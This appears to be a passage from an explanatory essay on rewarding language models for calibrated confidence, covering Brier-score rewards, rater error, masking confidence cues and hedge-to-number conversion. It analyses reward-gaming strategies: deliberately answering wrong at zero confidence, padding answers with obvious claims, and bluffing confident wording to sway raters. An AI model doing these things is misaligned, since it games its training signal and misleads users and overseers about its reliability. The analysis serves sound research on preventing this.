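The relative weight of correctness and squared error matters. If squared error counts double, an honest answer adds q − 2q(1 − q) to the constant, which is negative whenever q is below one half, while a deliberate mistake at 0% confidence adds nothing. The model should therefore deliberately answer wrong, at 0% confidence, on every question it would probably get wrong anyway. Tan and colleagues saw a partial version of this on reading questions with some of the source texts missing. Compared with rewarding correctness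 alone, double weight on squared error cut accuracy from 21% to 10% on the hardest questions and from 63% to 53% on the easiest. With equal weight, accuracy stayed close to the level reached by rewarding correctness alone.

The combined reward also slightly favors an unlikely guess over "I don't know". If "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer with 0% confidence, it earns 1, while a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 1.04 on average if the model labels it 20%. A developer who would rather have the model decline can add a bonus for it. A bonus of 0.25, for example, makes "I don't know" the better choice whenever a guess has less than a 50% chance of being right. Tan and colleagues leave open whether declining or a clearly labeled guess is better for users.

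In a long answer, a model scored on the average of its claims can also raise its score by adding obvious ones. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" at 99% confidence scores nearly 2 points. The developer still needs a separate rating of how useful the whole answer is.

### When the rater's verdict is wrong

When raters replace the answer key, the outcome in the formula becomes their verdict instead of the truth, so the model learns to predict that verdict.

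Suppose raters mark 20% of claims wrongly, whether the claims are true or false, and a model is right 90% of the time. Raters then mark 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of its answers as right. If its stated confidence is scored against these ratings, the model does best by stating 74%, although its accuracy is 90%. In general, a model with accuracy q does best by stating 0.2 + 0.6q, which ranges from 20% for a model that is always wrong to 80% for one that is always right.

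This error is fairly harmless because a more accurate answer still gets a higher number. A developer who knows the error rate can also undo the compression by subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.6, which turns 74% back into 90%. The developer can estimate the error rate by mixing claims with known answers into the raters' work.

Raters probably misjudge medical claims more often than opening dates, though, so a single correction for rater error would leave the model underconfident on one subject and overconfident on another. "I can't tell" verdicts give the formula no outcome, so the model gets the least feedback on obscure claims, where its confidence may be least reliable. Tan and colleagues warn that noise in grading may distort a model's confidence, but they didn't test how much.

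### Why the verdicts have to be masked

Rater error becomes much more damaging when it depends on how sure the answer sounds. Take a model that is right 60% of the time, and raters who accept 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones when they can't see its confidence. They accept 56% of its answers overall. The table shows the model's average reward, including the point for correctness, under different assumptions about how raters treat wrong answers:

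| What the model states | What raters see | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | Masked text | 20% | 1.31 |
| 95% | Masked text | 20% | 1.16 |
| 95% | The confident wording | 40% | 1.31 |
| 95% | The confident wording | 60% | 1.47 |

When raters can't see the model's confidence, claiming 95% lowers its score by 0.15. If raters see the confidence and it persuades them to accept 40% of the wrong answers, bluffing scores as well as honesty, and if they accept more, it scores better. The Brier rule still works as designed, but the model is changing the verdicts it is scored against.

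The 40% and 60% are invented, but the direction of the difference matches what Hosking and colleagues found: their raters reported fewer errors in assertive outputs. If hedges also make raters reject correct answers, as in the puzzle experiment, the reward would favor bluffing even more.

The strongest argument for combining masking with scoring is that a model scored without masking can be rewarded for persuading its raters. Masking alone isn't enough either, because it gives the model no reason to admit doubt. In a staged reveal, the score should use the verdict that raters locked in before the cues appeared. Masking protects only against the cues it hides, so a model could still gain from a wrong answer with a convincing argument, or from a confident tone that the mask misses.

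### Turning hedges into numbers

The formula needs a probability, but most answers contain words instead. The simplest solution is to ask the AI system for a number. The alternative is to convert its hedges into one.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, trained a small language model to score how sure an answer sounds. Four commercial models wrote answers at five levels of confidence, and online workers rated 10,000 of them from 0 to 100 for how sure they sounded. The small model, trained on part of this data, was typically off by about 7 points, compared with 14 to 20 points for OpenAI models given the same task. It ran in about a second, while the OpenAI models took 9 to 11 minutes.

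The seven-point figure is flattering because the researchers kept only about a quarter of the 50,000 human scores and dropped those far from the average for their confidence level, so the test leaves out much of the disagreement between readers. Only 64 of the 1,622 test expressions were highly confident, and those are the ones where a conversion error could hide unjustified confidence.

Readers disagree about what probability a hedge expresses, and for some words a single number is nearly useless. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites studies in which readers took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the same word to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event than a rare one. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared language models with a benchmark from 20 human studies and found that "possible" was the most variable expression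 for the models too. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* therefore represents each expression as a spread of probabilities, which records both the average interpretation and how strongly readers agree.

Language models vary as much as readers in the probabilities they attach to expressions of confidence. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that models mostly agree on the order of these expressions, with "almost certain" near the top, but attach different probabilities to the same one, which a single table would hide. Tao and colleagues used a converter they built to show how poorly current hedges track accuracy. On a set of hard factual questions, the confidence in GPT-5-mini's wording was off by 48 points on average, and still by 34 when the prompt told it to hedge if unsure.

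These problems matter less in training than in interpreting the hedges of a finished model. If the reward converts "probably" to 70%, the model gets the most reward by saying "probably" when its chance of being right is near 70%. It therefore learns to use the word that way, whatever it meant by it before. *ConfTuner* (2025) proves a version of this for a model that chooses from a fixed list of confidence levels. Under a form of the Brier score, the best strategy is always to pick the level closest to the true probability.

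The probabilities in the table need to match how the people who will read the answers understand each expression. If users take "probably" to mean 60%, a model that has learned to use it for 70% will sound less sure than it should. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its values from a meta-analysis of how people understand 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". A developer could keep only the expressions that readers agree on and leave out "possible".

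### What training for calibrated confidence has achieved

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, came close to masking with a reward model in place of the rater. They first attached random confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models favored the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. In one of their remedies, a program removes the stated confidence, the reward model scores the bare answer, and the program then adjusts that score:

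reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the bare answer, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 2, an answer that scores 3 earns 3.8 at 90% confidence and 2.2 at 10%. An answer that scores 1 earns 0.2 at 90% confidence and 1.8 at 10%.

On common-sense questions, this cut a Llama model's calibration error from 17 points with ordinary training to 5, without lowering accuracy. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. But the confidence was hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A right answer had a 58% chance of carrying a higher confidence than a wrong one, the same as before.

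The formula may explain part of this. The reward changes linearly with s, so the model does best by stating 100% when its expected score is above average and 0% when it is below. It never gains by stating 70%, whereas it could under the Brier rule.

The other remedy retrained the reward model to favor high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. On math word problems, this reduced the Llama model's calibration error by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Both remedies rely on preferences, so they can teach a model to be confident in false answers that people like.

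Damani and colleagues used the Brier rule with a reward for correctness. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on questions with answer keys and had it state a probability after each answer. For one version, they used 20,000 reading questions and removed some of the texts needed to answer, so that the model had good reason to be unsure. They trained another version on math and compared both with models that got a reward for correctness alone:

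| Test | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, with Brier rule | Calibration error, correctness reward | Calibration error, with Brier rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | 63.0% | 62.1% | 37 points | 3 points |
| Math | 72.9% | 72.7% | 26 points | 10 points |
| Six other question sets, after training on reading | 53.9% | 56.2% | 46 points | 21 points |

The model's confidence also became informative. On the reading questions, a right answer had a 69% chance of getting a higher probability than a wrong one, compared with 50% for the model trained on correctness alone. Telling the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a probability lowered its calibration error only from 37 points to 34, so most of the improvement came from the change in reward.

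Later studies have used the same approach. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward and adds the confidence that a model expresses while it reasons. Tan and colleagues got similar accuracy from rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence. Such rewards might suit medical advice, but the harshest one cut accuracy on the easier questions in a set of difficult math problems from 53% to 33%.

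The 21-point error on unfamiliar question sets is less than half the error that correctness training produced, but it is still too large for users to accept the stated numbers as accurate. A developer who scores confidence against raters' verdicts should therefore draw questions from all the subjects users ask about, including specialist subjects, where verdicts cost the most and raters make more mistakes.
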